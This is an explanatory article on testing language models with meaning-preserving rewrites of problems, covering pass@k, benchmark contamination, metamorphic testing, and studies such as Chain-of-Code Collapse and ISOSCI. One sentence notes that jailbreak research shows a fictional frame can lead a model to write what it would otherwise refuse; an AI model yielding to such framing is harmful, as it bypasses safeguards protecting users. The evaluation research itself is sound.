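# Meaning-preserving rewrites of reasoning problems: stories, games and changes of domain as tests of language models

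## Asking the same question in a different form

A meaning-preserving rewrite of a reasoning problem changes the text but keeps the logic and the correct answer. For example, a list of numbers might become a list of salaries, or a dry specification might become a story about a robot. Researchers give both versions to a language model and compare the results. If the model solves the original but fails the rewrite, this is some evidence that its success depended on the wording, though researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

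A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model continues from it with an answer, reasoning or code. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a model does something. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems whose answers are known or can be checked mechanically, and the score is usually the share the model gets right.

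### A coding problem and its hidden tests

Programming problems suit this kind of research because a computer can check the answers. An easy example is *Count Pairs Whose Sum Is Less Than Target*, from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises and contests. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the solver must count the pairs in the list whose sum is below the target.

Suppose the task is to count the pairs in the list [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1] that add up to less than the target, 2. The five positions make ten pairs. The first number, -1, combines with the four others to give 0, 1, 2 and 0, and three of those sums are below 2. The remaining six pairs give 3, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 4, none of which is below 2, so the answer is 3. A program could easily return 5 by including the two pairs that add up to exactly 2, or return 2 by ignoring the repeated 1, even though each 1 makes its own pair with -1.

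A model that attempts this problem has to write a program that works for any permitted list, so one right answer is weak evidence that the program is correct. Contest sites therefore print a few worked examples with the problem and keep further tests hidden. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 contest problems of this sort, with an average of about 17 tests each. It scores models by pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes every test.

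Before that benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They objected to the usual practice of comparing a model's program with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. Their general form, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they generate n programs for a problem, count the c programs that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For k = 1 this is c/n, the plain success rate. For a single problem, pass@1 is therefore the probability that one attempt succeeds, and the paper shows three problems for which it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

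Hidden tests can also be faulty. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because the original tests had accepted wrong programs. Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 software-repair tasks that one of the company's models had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Those are large, messy tasks taken from real software projects. A short contest problem leaves less room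 for such faults, but a model can still fail a test because the test is wrong.

### Scores that familiarity can raise

A high score is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen the problems before. Researchers call this contamination, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it to include paraphrases, translations and discussions of benchmark items as well as exact copies. Such material enters training data through scraped code repositories, blog posts and solution write-ups, and developers sometimes add it deliberately to raise a score.

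Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems of HumanEval by hand for this reason. Their model had trained on much of GitHub, a public store of code that already held many solutions to contest problems. HumanEval's own problems have since leaked into some models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other HumanEval problems that were not in the prompt, complete with their reference solutions and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. In all, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark. Its score of 100 drops to 3.66 if the leaked problems earn no credit, though the model could surely have solved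 some of them without having seen them, so 3.66 is a lower bound. Not every model reproduced so much of the benchmark, and the share for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9%.

A model can be familiar with a benchmark problem because it has seen a reworded version in training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish that data, for items that pose the same task as a benchmark problem in other words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site Codeforces. Standard filters look for matching strings of text, so they catch very few of these duplicates. The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of some problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems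 told as short narratives, at about the rate at which such duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy on other MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, but such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

One remedy is to use problems that are too new to have leaked. Jain and colleagues attach a release date to each problem, and they saw the scores of several models of the time, including GPT-4o, fall sharply on LeetCode problems published after the models' training data ended. But new problems differ from the old ones and may be harder. The other remedy is to keep the problem and change its appearance. Even trivial changes can lower scores. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that reordering the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by up to 13%.

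### The same pairs, with salaries

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) restates the pair-counting problem as a payroll problem. The model is given a list of employee salaries and a bonus threshold, and has to count the pairs of employees whose combined salaries fall strictly below the threshold. With salaries of -1, 1, 2, 3 and 1 and a threshold of 2, the answer is again 3. A program that solves the first version also solves the second after two variables are renamed.

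A perturbation is any deliberate change to a problem's text made to see whether the result changes. A semantically faithful rewrite is a perturbation that keeps the logic and the answer, so any systematic difference in results must come from the presentation. Looser changes do not support this inference. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a trial that slightly changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. The success rate of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a recent Chinese model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The model could have been over-familiar with the original tasks, but some of the altered tasks could also have been harder.

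It is best to compare originals and rewrites problem by problem, because equal averages can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a solver gets 70 out of 100 originals right, its clean accuracy, and 70 out of 100 rewrites. Ten problems may have gone from right to wrong while ten others went from wrong to right. Each of those twenty changes is a flip. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a study of how small linguistic changes affect models, counts flips in both directions. It scores each original and each modified item as 1 or 0, takes the absolute difference within each pair, and averages the differences. The solver in the example would get an instability score of 20%, even though its average accuracy is unchanged. Otmakhova and colleagues reason that a model which succeeds only after the wording changes is also relying on the wording.

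### From software testing to language models

The idea of judging a program by comparing its own outputs comes from software engineering. Ordinary testing needs an oracle, an independent source of the right output, and often there is none. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to confirm that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester does not know the true distance. Matching distances are weaker evidence, because the program may have made the same error twice.

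They also considered how a correct answer can hide a bug. One of their examples is a program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly reports the sixth position, even though it skips an element that it should have examined. Searching for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, exposes the bug, because the program finds neither. A benchmark is fairly similar. A right answer to the published version of a problem is one data point, and testing nearby versions shows whether a working method produced it.

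Pair counting has relations of this kind too. Shuffling the list must leave the count at 3, and so must adding 1 to every number and 2 to the target. Those relations check a finished program, whereas a rewrite changes the text from which the model writes the program. The hidden tests already serve as an oracle by supplying the right outputs. The second version adds evidence about whether the model still succeeds when the wording changes.

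Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the approach to programs that process language. Their method, CheckList, includes two kinds of test taken from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that it does not. One of their examples uses a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. A tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba should get the same label if "Cuba" is changed to "Canada". Google's commercial classifier failed 20.8% of the tests that switched place names in this way. In a directional test, the output should change in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, the classifier should not rate a tweet as more positive after the tester adds "You are lame." to it. Tests that require a change are needed because a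 classifier that labels every text neutral would pass every invariance test.

Swapping Cuba for Canada changes one word, and a reader can easily see that the sentiment is the same. Turning a problem into a story or moving it to another subject may replace nearly every sentence, and another language model usually does the rewriting from a prompt. Researchers then need to check that the answer has stayed the same.

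### What a wrong answer to the retelling could mean

Roh and colleagues designed their rewrites so that a failure would point to weak reasoning rather than a misunderstanding of the task, but whether such a design can succeed is the main point in dispute. On the salary version of the pair problem, one of their solvers, DeepSeek-14B, returned 0 instead of 3. They suggest that its program may have kept the old variable names where the tests expected the new ones, or that it contained a subtle logical error. Only the logical error would be evidence about its reasoning. A solver can also misread the problem. If it takes "below the threshold" to include the threshold itself, it will reason correctly about a slightly different problem and return 5. The rewrite can also be at fault. If the rewriting model drops the word "strictly" and writes "within the threshold", 5 becomes the right answer, but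 the test marks it wrong. Faulty rewrites are common enough to matter. When Otmakhova and colleagues had people check rewrites produced by a language model, only 70 to 90% were kept in most of their tests, and the rest lacked the requested change or no longer read fluently. Results can also differ by chance. A solver with a 0.17 probability of success on both versions of a problem will get different results on the two in about 28% of single-attempt comparisons.

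## What counts as the same problem

The salary version of the pair-counting problem changes little except the vocabulary, and nobody needs to know anything about payroll to solve it. Other rewrites keep less, and researchers who call two problems equivalent do not all mean the same thing by it. A rewrite can preserve any of these properties:

- the facts stated, which are the information that the text gives the solver;
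- the correct answer;
- the steps of the solution;
- the abstract structure, which consists of the objects, the relations between them and the goal, whatever names they carry;
- the knowledge required, meaning anything the solver has to know that the text does not supply;
- the difficulty, or how often (or how quickly) a particular group of solvers succeeds.

Small changes to the pair problem can preserve some of these properties but not others. The original problem is to count the pairs in the list [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1] whose sum is below 2, and the answer is 3.

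| Change to the problem | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for sums above 3 instead of below 2 | The answer, which is still 3 | The condition stated |
| Raise the target from 2 to 4 | The steps, structure and knowledge required | The target stated and the answer, now 7 |
| Give the target as "the atomic number of helium" | The answer and the structure | The knowledge required |
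| Add "Seven of the ten pairs do not fall below the target" | The answer and every original fact | The steps, since 10 − 7 is now enough |
| Add 48,617 to every number and 97,234 to the target | The answer, steps, structure and knowledge required | The numbers stated, and the difficulty for a person working by hand |

Difficulty depends on who is solving the problem. The large numbers in the last row slow a person down, but a computer program handles them as easily as the small ones. Whether two problems share the same steps also depends on the method used, because most problems can be solved in more than one way. For example, one can count the pairs by checking all ten, or by sorting the list and working inward from both ends.

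### A known rule between the two answers

Let a(x) be the correct answer to a problem x, and let T(x) be the rewritten problem. The rewrite T is faithful if

a(T(x)) = g(a(x))

for every problem x to which T applies, where g is a rule that the researcher knows in advance. Usually g is the identity, which means that the answer stays as it was.

This form comes from metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes cosines. Since cos(x) = cos(2π − x), the program should return the same value for x and 2π − x, so g is the identity. Since cos(π − x) = −cos(x), replacing x with π − x should flip the sign of the output, so g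 is negation.

The answers must match "for every problem" because they can match on one problem by coincidence. Asking for sums above 3 leaves the answer at 3 for the list in the example, but changes it from 1 to 0 for the list [0, 0]. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a tester can define one relation and then apply it to any number of generated inputs, which works only if the relation holds in general. Programming problems offer some protection against this kind of coincidence, because the hidden tests run the solver's program on many lists. When a question has one numerical answer, a researcher who compares only the two answers could easily miss the coincidence.

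Raising the target to 4 also fails the definition, since nobody can get the new answer, 7, from the old one, 3, without going back to the list. A researcher can still work out the new answer separately and use the problem, but it is a new problem of the same kind.

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites problems in a way that changes the correct answer by a known rule. It uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model that already knows some Welsh can answer a Welsh problem without working out the grammar, so the paper replaces the letters of each language with other letters, consistently throughout the problem. The correct answer to the new version is the old answer with the same replacements made.

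A rewritten problem needs a known rule for converting the old answer into the new one, but it must also give a solver enough information to reach the answer. Replacing letters consistently does not guarantee this. Turkish, for example, has a suffix similar to the English "-less", whose vowel depends on the last vowel before it. The suffix is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The two vowels in each pair share a lip shape and a tongue position, which gives the solver a pattern to find. If a replacement splits the pairs, the researcher can still convert the old answer into the new one, but the problem becomes much harder and possibly unsolvable. Khouja and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements that keep each pair together.

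### From the same answer to the same solution

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, define equivalence by the expected output. They treat an altered question as equivalent to the original if its reference answer does not change. Their alterations include typos, stray spaces and paraphrases, and lower accuracy by as much as 12%. When they validate the changes, they also require that each one preserve the information the solver needs. Randomly deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous, and breaking up "greater than" can change the logic of a question. The benchmark would still list the same reference answer, but that answer might no longer follow from the text.

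This standard seems reasonable for typos and spaces, which don't change the problem's structure or the knowledge it requires. It is too loose for larger rewrites. The hint about the seven pairs meets both conditions, because it keeps the answer at 3 and removes nothing, but it turns a counting problem into a subtraction.

A definition based on the solution rules out the hint. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, call problems isomorphic if they test the same concepts and have the same solution structure but differ in context and surface features. Their aim is practical: they want to give each student in an exam a different version of the same question. In one of their pairs, a traveller drags a backpack across asphalt at constant speed, and a dog pulls a sled across ice at constant speed. If the pull F slopes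 upward at an angle θ, the same equation governs both:

F cos θ = μ(mg − F sin θ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the backpack problem, the solver is given the force and must find the mass, which is about 10.3 kg. In the sled problem, the solver is given the mass and must find the force, which is about 50.9 newtons. The physics is the same, but neither answer follows from the other, so the pair is isomorphic but not a faithful rewrite. The backpack problem also states that the traveller pulls upward, while the sled problem gives only the rope's angle to the horizontal. A solver who imagined the rope sloping downward would get about twice the force.

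### IsoSci: one scheme, two sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, deliberately change the knowledge a problem requires. They wanted to know whether the reasoning mode of many language models, in which the model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, improves the reasoning itself or mainly helps the model recall facts. They argue that if two problems need the same reasoning but different facts, a model that solves only one must be missing the facts for the other.

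Their definition of an isomorphic pair has four conditions. The two problems must come from different sciences. They must have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values, converting a chain of units, or applying a conservation law. The items of knowledge they require (formulas, constants and named entities) must map one-to-one, so that swapping each item for its counterpart turns one solution into the other. Finally, the two problems must share none of these items.

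They took most of the benchmark's source problems from existing science benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners for them in another science. They kept 144 of 429 candidate pairs after having a panel of models rate them and balancing the set across physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. They then made five comparisons between a reasoning configuration and a standard one, using models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the comparisons switch reasoning on or off within a single model, Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three are between separate models: o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

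A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration solves and the standard one does not. Across the five comparisons, a pair of problems showed a gain in 69 cases: 41 only on the source problem, 22 only on the partner, and 6 on both. Abdaljalil and colleagues call the 63 cases with a gain on only one problem (91.3%) knowledge-dependent. They conclude that reasoning mode mainly retrieves facts on short science problems.

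Neither the problem pairs nor the count supports this conclusion. In the pair that Abdaljalil and colleagues present as representative, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres. The solver recalls PV = nRT and computes 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2, which is about 1.0 atmosphere. The chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls pH = −log √(K<sub>a</sub>C), substitutes the two numbers and gets about 2.87. Both solutions fit the scheme "recall, substitute, compute", but so does almost any textbook exercise with a formula. A model could know both formulas and still get only the acid problem wrong because it miscalculated the logarithm. The mapping is also doubtful. The paper lists two items of knowledge for the gas, the law and the constant R, and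 one formula for the acid, so the items map one-to-one only if the acid formula is split into parts.

Two more pairs in their appendix have similar flaws. In one, water flows at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm wide, and the solver has to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. The speed depends on the area, so the solver must square the ratio of the widths to get 8 m/s. The options also include 12 m/s, the result of forgetting to square. The partner problem, about gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so it needs no squaring. The other pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, once for oxygen intake and once for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems depend on the same statistical theorem, so the knowledge they require is not disjoint. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for both. That is right for the oxygen problem, but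 the numbers in the salt problem give about 0.88, so a model that solved it correctly would be marked wrong.

A more basic problem with the count is that gains were rare. Five comparisons on 144 pairs make 720 pair comparisons, or 1,440 comparisons of single problems. The 63 one-sided cases contribute one gain each and the 6 joint cases contribute two each, for a total of 75 gains and a rate p of 75/1,440, or about 5.2%. If gains on the two members of a pair were independent, a pair would show a one-sided gain with probability 2p(1 − p) and a joint gain with probability p². On average, 720 comparisons would then produce about 71 one-sided cases and 2 joint ones, so about 97% of the cases would be one-sided.

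The observed 91.3% is a little below that. A high percentage is therefore almost no evidence about knowledge, because any rare event will usually affect only one member of a pair. Even if half of all problems showed a gain, two thirds of the cases would be one-sided if the gains were independent. There were six joint gains, compared with the two expected by chance, so something shared between the partners might matter. But four of the six come from the comparison of QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, and that is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

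The scoring rule raises the figure further. Suppose the standard configuration solves the gas problem but not the acid problem, and the reasoning configuration solves both. The rule counts this as a one-sided gain, and so as evidence for knowledge, even though it is what one would expect if reasoning mode helped with harder calculations. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement on only the harder problem of a pair counts this way. This case was probably common, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each solved about 62% of the problems in their standard configurations.

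The two comparisons that hold the model fixed also showed hardly any benefit to explain. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9.

### Why equal difficulty is the hardest part

To test reasoning, a rewrite should keep the abstract structure in enough detail that each object, relation and operation in one version has a counterpart in the other. An unchanged answer or a shared scheme is not enough. The rewrite should also state every fact that bears on the answer and require no new outside knowledge, and its answer should follow from the original answer by a known rule. The salary version of the pair problem meets all these conditions, but the gas and acid pair does not. A rewrite that meets them can still be harder than the original, in which case a fall in accuracy might reflect the added difficulty.

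Psychologists have shown with the Tower of Hanoi that people can find one version of a problem much harder than an equivalent one. In this puzzle, discs of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, studied retellings of the three-disc puzzle that Hayes and Simon had introduced in the 1970s. In one, three monsters pass globes to each other, so the monsters stand for the pegs and the globes for the discs. In another, the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes, so each monster stands for a disc and each size for a peg. Every position and legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others, yet people took about twice as long when the monsters changed the globes' sizes as when they passed the globes. A later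 study found that the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to the limits of working memory. To check whether a monster may pass a globe, a person only has to compare globes at their current sizes, but to check whether a monster may change a globe, the person must also imagine its new size and keep that in mind during the comparison. People began with a long phase of slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly, and at a similar speed in every version. The search for a solution was the same in each version, and the extra time went into handling the rules. Language models do not have human working memories, so these ratios do not carry over to them. But the experiments show that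 problems with the same structure need not be equally hard.

A change of setting can also bring in physics that is easy to overlook. In one problem that Liu and colleagues gave their students, a 250 kg boat drifts toward a dock at 3.0 m/s against a water drag of 150 N. After 5.0 m it meets an elastic net, which stretches 2.0 m and stops it. The solver has to find the net's stiffness. The boat starts with 1,125 J of kinetic energy, and the drag removes 150 J per metre over all 7 m, because the boat is still in the water while the net stretches. That leaves 75 J for the net to absorb, which gives a stiffness of 37.5 N/m. If the solver stops counting the drag when the boat reaches the net, 375 J are left and the answer is five times too large. Qwen3-32B made this mistake, and student scores on the problem were among the lowest in its set.

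Liu and colleagues tested 20 such sets of problems in exams taken by more than 220 students. For 15 sets, they found no statistically significant difference in difficulty between the versions. This is limited evidence that the versions were equally difficult. The set with the widest spread of scores was among the 15, and 242 students were split among its 48 versions, about five per version, so only very large differences would have been statistically significant.

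Researchers need a measure of difficulty that is independent of the model under test, since a gap in that model's results is what they are trying to interpret. Counting steps does not work, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. Human scores are an imperfect alternative because people and models find different things hard. Liu and colleagues also gave many of their problems to 17 open language models and compared the models' accuracy with the students' across the versions in each set. In the 13 sets with results for both groups, the correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. The small number of students per version will have weakened these correlations, and some of the sets relied on pictures that the models could not see, but there is little sign that one group's scores can stand in for the other's.

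Testing people can show whether a rewrite has made a problem harder, even when the same reasoning steps solve it. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to the original or the re-lettered version of one of six fairly easy linguistics problems. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad had audited a sample of the re-lettered problems and confirmed that the same reasoning steps solved them, but people still scored 5.7% lower on the new versions, probably because the letter sequences looked strange. On the same six problems, the average score fell by 8.6% across all the models but by only 5.8% for the reasoning models, about as much as for people. The unfamiliar spelling could therefore account for the reasoning models' lower scores on these problems. The larger fall on the full benchmark, where the best scores went from about 0.59 to 0.48, is harder to interpret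 because the benchmark includes much more difficult problems that the human trial did not cover.

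## Narrative reframing, gamification and domain shift

Turning a problem into a story, a game or a problem about a new subject adds content, such as characters, a purpose or everyday knowledge, whereas re-lettering a linguistics problem changes only how the words look. Roh and colleagues, whose salary version of the pair-counting problem appeared earlier, tried all three on programming tasks in a paper released in June 2025 as *Break-the-Chain* and later renamed *Chain-of-Code Collapse*. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench in several ways.

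Narrative reframing, also called storytelling, retells the problem as a story or an adventure. Gamification recasts it as a challenge for players, robots or other agents. Domain shift replaces the problem's vocabulary with terms from another subject, so that an array of integers becomes a list of salaries or daily revenues.

Roh and colleagues chose stories and games because people often describe what they want informally, and a model then has to extract the formal task from the description. They used domain shift to test whether a model's knowledge of an algorithm depends on particular terms. The idea of using stories came from research on jailbreaks, in which a fictional frame leads a model to write something it would otherwise refuse. Roh and colleagues did not assume that stories would lower accuracy, and some models' accuracy rose.

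### What the prompts order

Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rewrote the problems. It was also one of the solvers, and it solved only 19 of the 100 original problems. Rewriting a problem does not require solving it, but a model that fails most of the problems could easily drop an important condition.

The storytelling prompt instructs the rewriter to turn the problem into an engaging story that preserves its logic, and to leave five sections unchanged: input, output, explanation, example and constraints. The gamification prompt calls for "a challenge involving agents or players" with a goal-driven structure, and its list of unchanged sections omits only the example. This omission probably matters little, since a LeetCode example consists of an input, an output and usually an explanation, which are all still on the list.

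The domain-shift prompt is looser. The rewriter must keep the logical structure and constraints but replace the nouns and context. The prompt has no instruction to preserve the input, output or examples, although Roh and colleagues write that all their templates include one. If the rewriter renames a list in the problem statement but leaves the old name in an example, the solver has to work out that both names refer to the same list.

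The storytelling prompt has a smaller discrepancy. Roh and colleagues quote an instruction to make the introduction "engaging and fun", but the template they print does not contain it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which wording they used.

Protecting the technical sections helps keep the answer fixed, but it also weakens the test. If the explanation in the pair problem lists the three qualifying pairs and their sums, a solver could infer the task from that list and ignore the story. Success on such a rewrite is therefore poor evidence that the solver can extract logic from a narrative.

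### How much of the text changes

Most research on rewording uses smaller edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that applies 68 kinds of edit, including typos, changes of layout and paraphrases. Tran measures their size by normalised edit distance, which compares two texts character by character and is 0 when they are identical. The median was 0.13 for edits to individual characters and 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, such as paraphrases.

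Roh and colleagues give no such figures for their rewrites. A story or a game usually replaces or adds whole sentences, so it should move more of the problem statement than a typo or a new layout does. Domain shift is harder to place, because it may replace only a few nouns and so move less text than a thorough paraphrase. The clearer difference is in what each change adds, as these versions of the pair problem show:

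| Change | The task afterwards | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Count the piars whose sum is below the target | Nothing |
| Reformatting | The same words, set out as a bulleted list | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Find how many pairs add up to less than the target | Nothing |
| Domain shift | Count the pairs of employees whose combined salaries are below the bonus threshold | Employees, and what the solver knows about pay |
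| Narrative reframing | A wizard can safely join two crystals if their charges add up to less than the target; count the safe pairs | A character, a danger and perhaps a motive |
| Gamification | A robot scores a point for each pair of tiles whose sum is below the target; find its score | A player, a scoring rule and perhaps an opponent |

Even a short addition can count as new content. Some of Tran's edits put a persona or an emotional remark before a question, and the model used to check whether edits preserved the meaning often classified the message as changed.

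In machine learning, "domain shift" more commonly means that the data a model is used on differ statistically from its training data, as when a spam filter trained on office email has to sort text messages. The two kinds of shift need not occur together. A typo can turn a familiar word into a rare sequence of characters, which moves the text away from the training data without changing its subject. Replacing an abstract array with salaries, a domain shift in Roh and colleagues' sense, may bring the text closer to the training data. They suggest that one of their solvers, Qwen2.5-Coder, did better on such versions because these resemble common programming tasks.

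### A salary of minus one

The salary version keeps the original list, [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1], and the threshold of 2, so one employee has a negative salary. The arithmetic still works, but salaries are not normally negative, and a solver that relies on this can go wrong in at least two ways.

A model might treat the -1 as a data error and remove it. No two of the remaining salaries add up to less than 2, so its program would return 0. Or it might keep the full list but skip any employee whose own salary already reaches the threshold, reasoning that a second salary can only raise the total. This shortcut is valid for real salaries, but here it skips the 2 and the 3, misses the pair of -1 and 2, and returns a count of 2 instead of 3.

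DeepSeek-14B did return 0 on this input, but that may be a coincidence. Roh and colleagues print an excerpt of its program without the loop, so readers cannot tell from it whether the program discarded the negative salary.

In this version, a solver that uses knowledge about pay can do worse than one that ignores it. To avoid this, the new subject has to allow the same values and operations as the old one. Daily profits and losses would work for the pair problem, because they can be negative and it makes sense to add them. Elevator floors, which Roh and colleagues also suggest, can be negative in buildings with basements, but adding two floor numbers makes no sense. In their prompt, they ask for an "equivalent" domain but don't tell the rewriter to check that it allows the same values and operations.

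A new subject can also make a problem easier. When the numbers are salaries, a solver is less likely to merge the two 1s and miss a pair, because two employees who earn the same are obviously two people.

### Motives and opponents

Stories can change a problem by giving a character a reason to want the answer. Suppose the wizard's five crystals have charges of -1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, and two crystals are safe together if their charges add up to less than 2. There are three safe pairs, as before. If the rewriter adds that the wizard needs to join as many safe pairs as possible before nightfall, this turns the counting problem into a matching problem, in which each crystal can belong to only one pair. The answer is then 1, because every safe pair includes the crystal with charge -1.

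Rewriting a problem as a game carries a similar risk, and the gamification prompt increases it by requiring a goal. Counting pairs has no goal beyond the count, so the rewriter has to invent one, and the rules of the game can change the answer. If a robot scores a point for every valid pair of tiles and puts the tiles back each time, its highest score is 3. If it must discard the tiles, its highest score is 1. If two robots take turns claiming pairs and may reuse tiles, the first robot gets 2. Adding an opponent may also lead the solver to look for a strategy, which the original problem did not need.

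The protected sections limit the damage, since the example still gives 3 as the output and a careful solver may notice that this conflicts with the altered statement. But a solver that follows the altered statement will fail the hidden tests, even though it solved the problem it was given.

### The same payoffs among executives and friends

When the original problem is a game, it is even harder to separate the story from the task. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four simple games under five cover stories, and ran each combination 300 times per model. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without knowing the other's choice. In their version, each player gets 5 points if both choose C and 3 if both choose D. If the choices differ, the player who chose D gets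 10 and the other gets 2. A player who wants the most points should choose D, because it gives 10 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects. But if both players choose D for this reason, each gets 3 points instead of the 5 they would have got if both had chosen C.

Lorè and Heydari tested language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with different cover stories, including one about chief executives about to meet and one about friends choosing between two codes of conduct. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimated the results from Lorè and Heydari's published charts. GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 business runs and in about 296 of the 300 runs between friends. From the business story to the friends story, cooperation rose from about 3% to 91% for LLaMa-2 and from about 9% to 32% for GPT-3.5.

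Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the two stories as versions of the same game. They call a framing payoff-equivalent if it has the same actions and payoffs as the original, up to a known relabelling. In symbols, if the framing f renames each player's actions by maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, then for every pair of actions a₁ and a₂ and each player i,

u<sub>i</sub><sup>f</sup>(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = u<sub>i</sub>(a₁, a₂)

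where u<sub>i</sub> is player i's payoff. Both stories meet this condition if the payoffs are simply the numbers of points.

But the stories also give the players different goals. The executive must choose the strategy that will bring "the largest profit to your firm". The friend must choose the code that will be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit the friend's own values, "measured by a subjective score in points". In both stories, the second prompt sets out the payoffs and includes an instruction to aim for the highest score.

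Whether GPT-4 made a mistake depends on what the friend's points measure. If they already include everything the friend cares about, D is still the better choice and the story should make no difference. If the friend wants the pair to do well together, the calculation changes. Choosing C gives a combined score of 10 if the other friend cooperates and 12 if not, while choosing D gives 12 or 6. Let q be the probability that the other friend cooperates. C then gives the higher expected total if

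10q + 12(1 − q) > 12q + 6(1 − q),

which holds when q is below 0.75. A friend who expects both of them to reason alike, and so to make the same choice, should also prefer C, since 10 is more than 6. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain one of its choices in this story, it cited the goal of benefiting the friendship. A model's explanation may not reflect how it actually chose, but this one repeats the instructions in the prompt.

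The story is therefore more than presentation, and the results do not show that GPT-4 reasoned badly about a fixed problem. Lorè and Heydari seem to have moved toward this view. In the 2023 version they described the influence of context as a lapse in rationality, but in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) they warn against reading departures from standard game theory as irrationality.

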